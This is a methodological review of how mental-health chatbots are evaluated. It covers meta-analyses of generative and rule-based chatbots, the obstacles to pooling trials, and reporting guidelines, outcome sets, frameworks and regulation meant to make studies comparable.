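Zhang found an average effect of 0.30 across all mental health problems (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). The published prediction interval runs from −0.85 to 1.67, but its midpoint is 0.41 instead of 0.30, so it may come from a different calculation. The variances in the paper imply an interval of about −1.0 to 1.6, which is about as wide. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, generative chatbots would give no average benefit, or make people worse, in about 30% of settings.

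The number of participants also needs correcting. Zhang reports 6,314 for the 14 trials, but the whole review covers 26 studies with 5,469 people. The 14 trials had about 2,400 participants in total, so the 6,314 figure probably counts many people more than once.

The wide range of effects is unsurprising because the trials tested such different uses. Some treated adults with depression, while others gave information to patients awaiting surgery or helped Chinese students who were nervous about speaking English. Pooling them can show whether generative chatbots tend to reduce distress of any kind, but it is a poor way to estimate what a particular therapy chatbot will do for depression.

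Zhang tested three moderators, which are features that might explain why effects differ. Chatbots designed mainly for social interaction had an average effect of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for those designed for tasks. The type of comparison group and the presence of human help made no significant difference. But trials weren't randomly assigned to use social or task-oriented chatbots. Zhang counts a program that answers questions before an operation as task-oriented, so the result may partly reflect the difference between treating low mood and preparing someone for surgery. It doesn't show that making the same program more sociable would help its users.

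In Du and colleagues' study, only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression was statistically significant. The LLM chatbots' estimated effect was larger but came from just three studies, so the difference in significance doesn't show that rule-based chatbots work better. When the team compared the two types directly, the LLM chatbots' advantage for depression was 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.75), which means either type could be considerably better. For anxiety, the LLM chatbots' advantage was 0.53 (−0.26 to 1.31).

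The two groups of studies also differed in their participants and comparison treatments, as well as their software. Of the five LLM studies that measured anxiety, two involved patients about to have an operation and one involved breastfeeding mothers. Three of the five compared the chatbot with help from doctors or nurses, whereas most of the rule-based studies used books or no treatment. It may be easier to calm a patient by explaining an anaesthetic than to reduce long-standing anxiety with a self-help program, whichever technology the chatbot uses.

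The two meta-analyses differ in which chatbots they count as generative. Zhang lists the Chinese chatbot XiaoE as generative and another, Emohaa, as a hybrid. Du and colleagues counted both as rule-based, as the number of studies in each of their groups shows. The results of the two meta-analyses are also not independent, because five trials appear in both.

Neither supports ranking one type above the other. Zhang included no purely rule-based programs and excluded trials in which both groups used a chatbot. That ruled out a trial comparing retrieval-based chatbots with GPT-based ones, the kind of evidence needed to rank them. The newer meta-analysis by Gong, Yao and colleagues found similar effects on depression for rule-based chatbots (0.59) and AI-based ones (0.52), but its AI group includes any program that uses AI to interpret messages, even if AI does not write the replies.

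Two other recent meta-analyses also found positive average effects on depression. Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, found 0.36, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found 0.40. Both include the trials of XiaoE and Emohaa, as do the three meta-analyses by Zhang, by Du and by Huang, so the five averages are not independent. A flaw in either trial would affect all of them.

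### What makes trials hard to pool

#### Instruments

Teams often measure the same thing in different ways. About three-quarters of the instruments that Jabir and colleagues listed appeared in only one study, and the problem is worse for user experience than for depression. Gong, Yao and colleagues wanted to pool results on engagement and satisfaction but decided they could not. Some teams reported average satisfaction on a five-point scale, while others reported the share of users who were satisfied. Engagement could mean messages, sessions or completed modules. Programme completion ranged from 2.8% to 94%, and some of that variation may be due to different definitions of completion.

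#### Comparison groups

A chatbot should look better against a waiting list than against a useful alternative. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* lists effects on depression of 0.44 against an e-book, 0.98 against a waiting list and 1.53 in a study that compared users only with themselves before they started. These results fit the expectation, but the studies tested different chatbots.

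The larger meta-analyses do not show the same pattern. Gong, Yao and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.60 against active comparisons and 0.49 against passive ones such as waiting lists. Hang and colleagues found 0.49 against active comparisons, 0.38 against information and 0.20 against a waiting list or assessment alone. The differences between these effects were not statistically significant. The active comparisons in Gong, Yao and colleagues' analysis also range from usual treatment and other therapies to conditions designed only to give people attention. Trials with active comparisons may also have recruited people with more room to improve. A better test would randomly assign people in one trial to the chatbot, a book or a waiting list, so that both comparisons involved the same chatbot and similar participants.

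#### Duration

Zhang's meta-analysis includes both a study of a single 20-minute conversation and the eight-week Therabot trial. A person's mood can improve after a short conversation without any lasting change in depression, so the two studies may not measure the same kind of benefit.

Du and colleagues suggest that four to eight weeks may be a critical period for rule-based chatbots. The average effect on depression was 0.04 for shorter programmes, 0.38 for programmes of four to eight weeks and 0.44 for longer ones. This is some evidence that programmes shorter than four weeks are less effective, but it gives no reason to stop at eight weeks. When the team analysed duration in days as a continuous variable, it had no significant relationship with the effect. Gong, Yao and colleagues also found larger effects in longer programmes, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

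#### Model versions

Readers often cannot tell which software a pooled result describes because, as Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues note, studies rarely identify the model version. Zhang's list of trials includes three unnamed chatbots. Another trial treats ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity as a single intervention, although three different companies make them.

Differences between trials' results are harder to explain when papers omit the chatbot's version number. If one trial of "ChatGPT" succeeds and another fails, the participants may have differed, or the second team may have used a different model. A meta-analyst can test whether age or duration explains the difference, because papers usually report them, but can't do the same for the software without version numbers.

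#### Prompts and other software

Two studies can use the same version of a model and still test different treatments, for example if one team instructs it to lead users through therapy exercises and the other tells it only to be supportive. Du and colleagues found that studies often leave out these instructions, the data used to adapt the model and the dates of updates.

Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues published the full prompt for their own chatbot, so other researchers can see what the model was told to do and decide whether another chatbot is similar enough for the results to be pooled. Using the same prompt doesn't guarantee the same replies, especially after a company withdraws a model.

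Meta-analysts can't always solve these problems by giving more weight to better trials, because they disagree about which trials are better. For example, Zhang rated the risk of bias as high in a trial comparing a Hong Kong chatbot with a nurse hotline, while Huang, Li and colleagues used the same assessment tool and rated it as low.

### Would the chatbot help other people?

A trial's results can be correct for its participants without applying to other people. Of the 26 studies in Zhang's review, 13 recruited students and 20 recruited people from outside clinical services. Only one focused on adolescents and three on older adults.

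A chatbot may look less effective when it is tested on healthy participants, because someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 4 can't improve by five points. Hang and colleagues found an average effect on depression of 0.12 in nonclinical samples, 0.47 in people with symptoms below the level of a diagnosis and 0.32 in clinical samples. There were only two nonclinical trials and three clinical ones, and the overall difference among the three groups was not quite statistically significant. Still, a weak result in healthy students may not rule out a benefit for people with symptoms.

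Applying results from people with mild symptoms to people with severe illness is more dangerous than the reverse. Students with mild symptoms may be able to complete exercises that someone with severe depression can't, and they may need less help in a crisis. Du and colleagues excluded people at risk of suicide and those with psychotic disorders, so their average effect can't show that a chatbot is safe or useful for those groups, who may use a public chatbot anyway.

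Hang and colleagues found larger effects on depression in trials with younger participants, but neither Du and colleagues nor Gong, Yao and colleagues found a significant relationship with age. Even if the result from Hang and colleagues is correct, it compares trials by their participants' average age. Trials with older people may have used different chatbots or recruited people with other illnesses, so the result doesn't show that a 60-year-old would benefit less than a 20-year-old from the same program. Researchers would have to compare older and younger people within the same trials to test that.

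### Languages and questionnaires

Most of the published evidence is in English, but English is less dominant in the chatbot conversations themselves. Gong, Yao and colleagues searched three Chinese databases, yet all 29 trials they included were published in English. Ten of the 26 studies in Zhang's review took place in China, and eight of those used chatbots in Chinese. The United States and China together account for most of the studies in several reviews. A few trials come from elsewhere. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* includes one with 487 people in Malawi, but a single trial can't show how well chatbots work across Africa.

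A trial in English is weaker evidence of how well a chatbot will work in other languages if the chatbot uses an LLM than if it follows a carefully translated script. A local therapist can check a translated script but not everything an LLM might write, and an LLM's replies may be worse in languages that were rare in its training data.

The chatbot Tess reduced depression and anxiety among students in the United States but not in Argentina. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because culture can reverse a chatbot's effect. Culture may have mattered, but Hang and colleagues' description shows that the trials also differed in length and participants. The American trial lasted two to four weeks and involved students with some symptoms, while the Argentine trial lasted eight weeks and used a nonclinical sample. The Argentine students may therefore have had less room to improve.

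The questionnaires add another uncertainty. In a 2025 review, Gong, Wen and colleagues found that studies relied heavily on scales from Western countries. If people in another country understand the questions differently, their scores may not mean the same thing. This is less serious within one trial, because both groups answer the same translation and any distortion may affect them similarly. It matters more when someone compares a three-point improvement in Poland with one in Japan. Before making that comparison, researchers should test whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both countries, which is called measurement invariance.

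### Other conditions and newer models

A benefit for one condition may not extend to another, even among the same users. The ten trials in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* had an average effect of 0.40 on depression, but the eight that also measured anxiety had an average effect on it of only 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.15). Gong, Yao and colleagues found a clearer effect on anxiety, 0.26, but this was about half the effect they found on depression.

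These meta-analyses measured mental health, so they are weak evidence about chatbots for physical illness. In 14 of the 29 trials that Gong, Yao and colleagues reviewed, though, participants had depression or anxiety alongside other symptoms or conditions, such as arthritis, diabetes or frequent headaches. The effect on anxiety was larger in these trials than in the others (0.41 compared with 0.15). This is encouraging for a clinic treating anxious patients with diabetes, but it does not show that a chatbot would improve their blood sugar.

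Researchers can test a chatbot in people with a different condition instead of assuming that it will work for them. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* tested Woebot in people with tinnitus. A separate trial was worthwhile because exercises that help with low mood may not help someone kept awake by a constant noise.

Model versions raise a similar problem. Zhang's "generative" group includes Therabot and GPT-4 as well as an early version of Replika and Elomia, which was tested in 2021. These programs differ so much that their average result doesn't describe any one of them. The search also ended in March 2025, before the release of the models people use now. As with a single trial, the average is most useful for a new program that delivers the same treatment.

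### Which comparisons are sound?

The best way to compare two chatbots is to randomly assign similar people to them and measure the same outcome at the same time. The trial of a generative and a rule-based Woebot did this, so differences between studies cannot explain its result. However, the result applies only to those two versions, not to generative and rule-based chatbots in general.

Researchers can also compare two chatbots through a shared comparison group. Suppose chatbot A has an effect of 0.5 against a waiting list in one trial and chatbot B has an effect of 0.3 against a waiting list in another, each with a standard error of 0.15. The estimated difference is 0.2, with a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.21. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.62, so neither chatbot is clearly better. Researchers must also assume that the two trials had similar participants,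 lengths and waiting lists.

Pooling is reasonable for a specific question, such as whether chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy reduce depression over a few weeks in adults with symptoms. Results from Gong, Yao and colleagues suggest that they do on average, although the team rated the certainty of the evidence as low. A health service can use that average to decide whether such chatbots are worth considering. To choose a particular chatbot, it should look for trials of that chatbot in patients like its own and compare the results in PHQ-9 points where possible.

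Replies from different models can also be fairly compared if everything except the model stays the same. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B the same prompt and had four researchers play the same three invented patients in English and Spanish. The researchers then rated 816 exchanges. GPT-4o scored higher on clarity and completeness, but the models did not differ significantly in accuracy or safety. The raters belonged to the team that built the platform, so independent raters would make the result more convincing. A developer using that prompt still has a reason to prefer GPT-4o's replies.

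## Can shared frameworks and reporting rules make evaluations comparable?

Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues could compare two models fairly because they ran both tests themselves, with the same prompt. For separate teams to get comparable results, they have to agree on some things before they start. Researchers have proposed four kinds of agreement.

| Remedy | What teams agree on | What it would mean for the three hypothetical teams |
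|---|---|---|
| Core outcome set | What to measure | The psychology team would measure depression as well as satisfaction |
| Reporting guideline | What to disclose | All three teams would publish the chatbot's version and instructions |
| Multi-dimension framework | What to consider | Each team would check the same list of qualities, such as accuracy and empathy |
| Staged testing | In what order to test | The medical team would start only after the other two had good results |

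Core outcome sets help most in making results comparable, because teams that use the same set measure at least some of the same outcomes. Two teams can follow the same reporting guideline in full and still have no outcomes in common, although readers will notice the mismatch more easily.

### How researchers agree on core outcomes

A core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a specific condition should report, according to the web page *About COMET*. The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) brings together people who develop and use these lists. According to *How to reach agreement*, a study of consensus methods, reviewers had identified 198 core outcome sets by 2014 and 366 by 2018.

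Developers of a core outcome set typically first review earlier research for possible outcomes, as *Identifying and measuring important outcomes for evaluating the impact of pharmacist prescribing* explains. They then often run a Delphi study, in which participants rate each outcome anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The organisers decide beforehand how much agreement an outcome needs to be included. *A core outcome set of patient-reported experience measures for primary care* used this method to choose measures of patients' experience, so core sets need not be limited to symptoms.

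*Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions* applied the method to online chat between young people and human clinicians. A total of 100 people, in panels of young people, researchers and clinicians, took part in three rounds. An outcome passed if at least 75% of members in each of two or more panels rated it very important or essential. Eleven outcomes passed, including reduced distress and feeling heard and validated.

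The choice of rule can change which outcomes make the list. Suppose that 18 of 20 young people, 16 of 20 clinicians and 30 of 60 researchers rate reduced loneliness as essential. That outcome passes under the panel rule because support exceeds 75% in two panels. If the organisers counted everyone together, support would be 64% and the outcome would fail.

No core outcome set for health chatbots appears to exist, and there is no clear sign that anyone is developing one. The closest COMET project, *Exploring artificial intelligence applications in core outcome set*, studies how AI could help people produce core outcome sets rather than what chatbot trials should measure. The list for youth online chat is closer in subject, but its panels were thinking about human clinicians, so they had little reason to consider unsafe generated replies or dependence on a program.

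A core outcome set for depression would suit trials of drugs, therapy and chatbots, so researchers may not need one list of outcomes for every health chatbot. Sharing a set would help guideline writers compare these treatments. Chatbot researchers could add a few outcomes of their own, such as harm from unsafe replies. They would also have to agree on which questionnaires to use.

### What should a chatbot study disclose?

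The main reporting guideline for chatbots is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) describes how it was developed. The collaborative first reviewed 137 studies, fewer than 40% of which reported details such as the test date or the number of prompts. In a Delphi study, 531 people then rated 140 possible items, and a panel of 48 settled on 12 items with 39 subitems. The table shows the main items and subitems.

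| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, date of release or last update, whether it is proprietary, and any further training |
| Prompts | The full text, who wrote them and how |
| Queries | Date, city and country, route of access, whether each prompt had its own chat session, and every reply |
| Scoring | The standard for a good reply, who judged the replies and whether they knew which chatbot had written them |
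| Results | How replies departed from the standard, and any harmful, biased or misleading content |
| Openness | Funding, conflicts of interest, ethics approval, the study protocol and access to data |

Some of these details look trivial but can explain why two studies disagree. For example, one team may have asked all its questions in a single session, so that earlier answers influenced later ones.

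CHART applies to studies in which researchers ask a generative chatbot questions and evaluate its replies, so the computer science team would use it if the chatbot in the example is generative. A team can follow every item and still choose a poor measure, such as BLEU, because CHART covers what researchers report, not how good their methods are.

The medical team ran a randomised trial, which falls under CONSORT-AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general checklist for randomised trials. The additions include the algorithm's version, how people interact with it and an analysis of its errors. The CHART Collaborative plans extensions for other study designs and advises trial teams to use both checklists until those are ready.

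DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early, small-scale use of AI with real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, with an emphasis on safety and on how people work with the system. It is meant for AI that supports clinical decisions, so it suits a chatbot that helps a nurse judge how urgently patients need care, but not one that people use alone at home. The psychology team, which gave a self-help chatbot to 80 adults without a comparison group, therefore has no guideline that fits its study well. It could combine CHART with STROBE, a general checklist for studies that observe people without assigning them to treatments.

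### Testing in stages

Vasey and colleagues compare the development of medical AI with that of drugs. Developers first test a system on existing data, and may then run it in a clinic without letting it affect care. The next step is a small study in which it does affect care, similar to the first two phases of drug trials. The last steps are large comparative trials and monitoring after release. For health chatbots, *Frameworks, Methodologies, and Tools for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Salinas-Layana, Jiménez-Molina and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence that another team proposed: feasibility and usability, efficacy, effectiveness, and implementation. Efficacy usually means benefit under controlled conditions, and effectiveness means benefit in ordinary use.

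In such a sequence, the three hypothetical teams' claims would no longer seem to compete. Good replies to 500 messages would justify giving the chatbot to 80 people, and good results with those 80 would justify a trial. The benchmark would thus serve as a screening tool. This works only if all three teams test the same version of the chatbot, or repeat the earlier tests after an update.

The teams would also need pass marks. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for mental health lists a usability score and the proportion of users whose symptoms improve substantially or go away. For usability, it recommends testing a product before release and comparing each later version with that result. This helps a developer notice that a new version is harder to use, but a clinic can't use it to choose between two products because each has its own baseline.

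### One framework and three teams

Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation metrics for evaluating effectiveness of healthcare conversations powered by generative AI*, propose four groups of measures for health chatbots in general:

- Accuracy covers whether replies are relevant, concise, current and factually correct, and whether the chatbot copes with unclear or misleading messages.
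- Trustworthiness covers safety, privacy, bias and whether users can understand the reasons for a recommendation.
- Empathy covers emotional support, personalisation, fairness between groups of users, and whether people with little medical knowledge can follow the replies.
- Performance covers the memory and computation that the model needs, which affect its speed and usability.

Evaluators first specify the type of user, the area of health and the task, because these affect what counts as a good reply. A doctor may need an exact dose, for example, while a patient may need a more cautious answer. Evaluators then talk to the chatbot and score it on each measure from the user's point of view.

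In the example, all three teams would specify adult patients, depression and emotional support. Each would then have to add a lot to its study.

| Team | What it measured | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Quality of replies to test messages | Checks of facts, safety, privacy and bias; ratings of emotional support and clarity; speed and computing needs |
| Psychology | Satisfaction | Accuracy and safety ratings for a sample of conversations; specific questions about emotional support and clarity; checks of privacy and bias; speed and computing needs |
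| Medical | Change in PHQ-9 scores | Measures from all four groups |

The medical team would have the most to add, although it was the only one to measure depression. None of the framework's four groups includes a change in users' health, so the other two teams could complete the framework without learning whether anyone's depression had improved. The framework would make the teams' descriptions of the chatbot more similar, but they would also need a core outcome set to compare its effects on patients. If the teams had the same version of the chatbot, they could share much of the extra work, including a single set of privacy and safety tests.

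Abbasian and colleagues also want to combine the scores into a leaderboard. Suppose chatbot A scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for empathy, and chatbot B scores 70 and 85. If the two measures count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If accuracy counts double, A wins by 80 to 75. Even with a shared list of measures, evaluators still have to decide which matter most, and the answer may differ between a symptom checker and a chatbot for lonely people.

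### A framework that changes with the software

In October 2026, Golden and Aboujaoude proposed a "living" meta-framework for generative AI in mental health, a shared structure that would bring existing frameworks together and change with the technology. An international consortium would maintain it, and its members would include researchers, clinicians, developers, regulators and people who have had mental health problems.

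Every conversational mental health tool would have to meet basic criteria for transparency, privacy, crisis referral and marketing claims. Tools with riskier functions would need more evidence and closer monitoring. The consortium would judge risk by what a tool claims to do and what it actually does, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by calling a therapy chatbot a wellness companion.

Each evaluation would apply to one documented version of the model, and an update or a noticeable change in behaviour would require a new evaluation. A public registry would record the date and the versions of the tool, the model and the criteria. National centres would pool reports of harm in a common format, as they already do for drugs. Pooling the reports could reveal harms too rare to show up in most trials.

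The registry would let readers see which software each result describes. But if the criteria change often, a chatbot that meets the 2027 criteria and one that meets the 2029 criteria may have passed quite different tests. The consortium could reduce this problem by keeping a few measures the same in every version.

The proposal also depends on money and cooperation that nobody has yet secured. Golden and Aboujaoude would accept industry funding but cap it, pool it and bar funders from evaluating their own or competing products. The first steps they propose are more modest: a working group, a document that maps existing frameworks onto shared categories, a pilot registry and a fixed schedule for reviews.

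### What do regulators ask for?

A regulator could make companies use the same measures by refusing to approve products that haven't been tested with them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to consider what evidence to require. In November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Golden and Aboujaoude report that the meeting covered the devices' benefits and risks, the evidence companies should provide before selling them, and monitoring after they are on the market. The committee can only make recommendations, so the meeting created no binding requirements.

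At the time, the FDA had authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Weeks later it cleared the first software device that lets patients interact directly with an LLM, which has a narrow role in managing insulin. Golden and Aboujaoude take this as a sign that a route to approval exists for generative AI, although no mental health product had completed it by October 2026.

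Other rules depend on where a company operates and what it claims. The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that qualify as medical devices as high risk. Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI from delivering therapy, and states including Rhode Island and Maine did the same in 2026. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure and privacy safeguards. California and New York require these chatbots to detect crises and refer users to help. Many of the state laws do not cover general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for emotional support.

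These state rules barely address whether a chatbot has to work. A company could meet a crisis-referral requirement without evidence that its product reduces depression. None of the rules Golden and Aboujaoude describe gives researchers a common list of outcomes, so regulation has so far done little to make studies comparable.

### Have reporting rules improved reporting?

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials of medical AI, including seven of chatbots, against CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90% of the items, but 37 of those items came from the general CONSORT checklist, which researchers had used for years. Only 20% of the trials met the requirement to report the algorithm's version.

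Only ten of the 65 trials reported using CONSORT-AI, and only three of the 52 journals recommended or required it. Those ten trials met a median of 96% of the checklist's items, compared with 84% for trials that did not report using any guideline. The checklist may have helped, but teams that choose to use one may also be more careful in general. Newer trials did not score significantly better than older ones, although the period was short.

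A later review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), examined 74 reports published up to April 2026, all on generative AI. Nine cited CONSORT-AI, and seventeen (23%) fully reported the AI version. None of the 72 reports to which the item applied fully described how researchers handled poor-quality input. In the earlier review, 63% of trials had met this item.

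The two reviews used the same checklist but scored it differently, so readers can't compare their percentages directly or conclude from them that reporting became worse. When an item didn't apply to a trial, Martindale and colleagues counted it as met, whereas Ko and colleagues left the trial out. Ko and colleagues also split most items into several questions and required a satisfactory answer to all of them. For example, they asked whether the version had changed during the trial and whether earlier studies had used the same one, so a team that named its model precisely could still fail that item.

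Part of the problem is that CONSORT-AI suits older kinds of AI better. A team testing software that reads X-rays can set a minimum image resolution, but a message from an anxious person has no obvious equivalent. Ko and colleagues also point out that the checklist has no items for system prompts or for the settings that affect how a model generates text. A trial could meet all 14 AI items without disclosing the instructions that made a general LLM behave like a therapist.

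Researchers have begun to use CHART, but it is too new for a good comparison of studies from before and after it. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* tested answers to Chinese-language questions about loss of part of the visual field, and recorded model identifiers, test dates and prompting methods as CHART recommends. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, includes a completed checklist. Two examples are not enough to tell how many teams follow the guideline.

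Studies that follow CHART still choose different measures. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* used eight, including four separate scores for information quality. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study on recurrent mouth ulcers, used a different combination. It also states that completing the checklist did not validate its way of evaluating replies. Readers can see exactly what each team did, but they can't combine the results just because both teams used CHART.

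Better reporting would also leave some obstacles to pooling results. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management*, a review, found that most studies did not explicitly describe the chatbot's characteristics, which a reporting guideline could fix. But the main reason the reviewers could not pool the trials was that the participants differed too much, and better reporting would not have changed that.

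### Do new frameworks add to the variety?

Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven frameworks for generative AI in mental health, including one of their own, and concluded that the developers mostly agree about values but have duplicated each other's work. The frameworks overlap heavily on safety and on whether replies are appropriate, but score these qualities differently. One labels each reply as safe or unsafe. Golden and Aboujaoude's framework scores whether a tool can recognise a crisis and respond to it. A third rates nine qualities, including trust and memory of earlier conversations, but has no separate category for safety.

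None of the seven frameworks reports involving people with experience of mental health problems in choosing its criteria, and none includes a procedure for its own revision. No one outside the teams that created the frameworks has tested them, and two of those teams tested theirs on their own chatbots. Two independent groups might therefore use the same framework and score the same chatbot differently. Agreement between independent raters is a basic requirement for any framework intended to make products comparable.

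The number of frameworks and reporting recommendations keeps growing. *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression* includes its own reporting recommendations, and *Conversational Agents in Health Care* describes DISCOVER, a framework for designing and evaluating rule-based health chatbots. Another group, from universities and companies such as Microsoft, produced 271 evaluation questions for health chatbots. Each project may be reasonable on its own, but if five teams use five different frameworks, their results may be no easier to compare than if they had used none, and readers also have to learn five sets of categories.

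Mapping the frameworks onto shared categories, as Golden and Aboujaoude suggest, would at least show where they overlap, but it would not let researchers convert a score on one into a score on another. To do that, they would have to apply both frameworks to the same chatbots and check whether the rankings were similar.

Journals may influence reporting more than another framework would, because authors want to publish. Martindale and colleagues found that trials in journals that required the general CONSORT checklist met a median of 92% of reporting items, compared with 82% in other journals. The difference may arise because stronger journals attract better trials, but a requirement would be easy to try. In an editorial in *JMIR Mental Health*, Birk and colleagues (2026) set out standards for papers on digital mental health, partly in response to the number of submissions about LLMs.

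### Why some variety is useful

Requiring every study to use the same measures would be a mistake, because researchers ask different questions. To find out whether a chatbot explains a genetic test clearly, researchers need to measure what patients understood, and they would learn almost nothing about that from PHQ-9 scores. A designer choosing between two menus needs to know where users get stuck, and would learn little from measuring symptoms eight weeks later.

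New harms may also need new measures. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that safety research should examine what happens to people after they talk to a chatbot, including whether they become more certain of a belief, feel an urge to continue, or sleep badly. Researchers who fixed a list of outcomes when most chatbots followed scripts would probably have left out whether a chatbot strengthens false beliefs. If the rules had also barred them from measuring anything else, they would have had to break those rules to study the problem.

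A core outcome set avoids most of this difficulty because it is only a minimum. The COMET Initiative states that studies can measure other outcomes as well. Suppose ten teams each choose one of five satisfaction questionnaires at random. On average, only nine of the 45 pairs of studies will use the same one. If all ten teams add one agreed questionnaire, every pair will have a measure in common, and each team can keep the questionnaire it chose.

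Participants may answer carelessly or drop out if the extra questionnaire makes a study too demanding, and a team with little money may measure only the core outcomes. The minimum set of outcomes therefore has to be small, and it should differ by purpose. Trials of chatbots for depression could share a measure of symptoms and a way of recording harm, while studies of symptom checkers could share a measure of whether people chose the right level of care.
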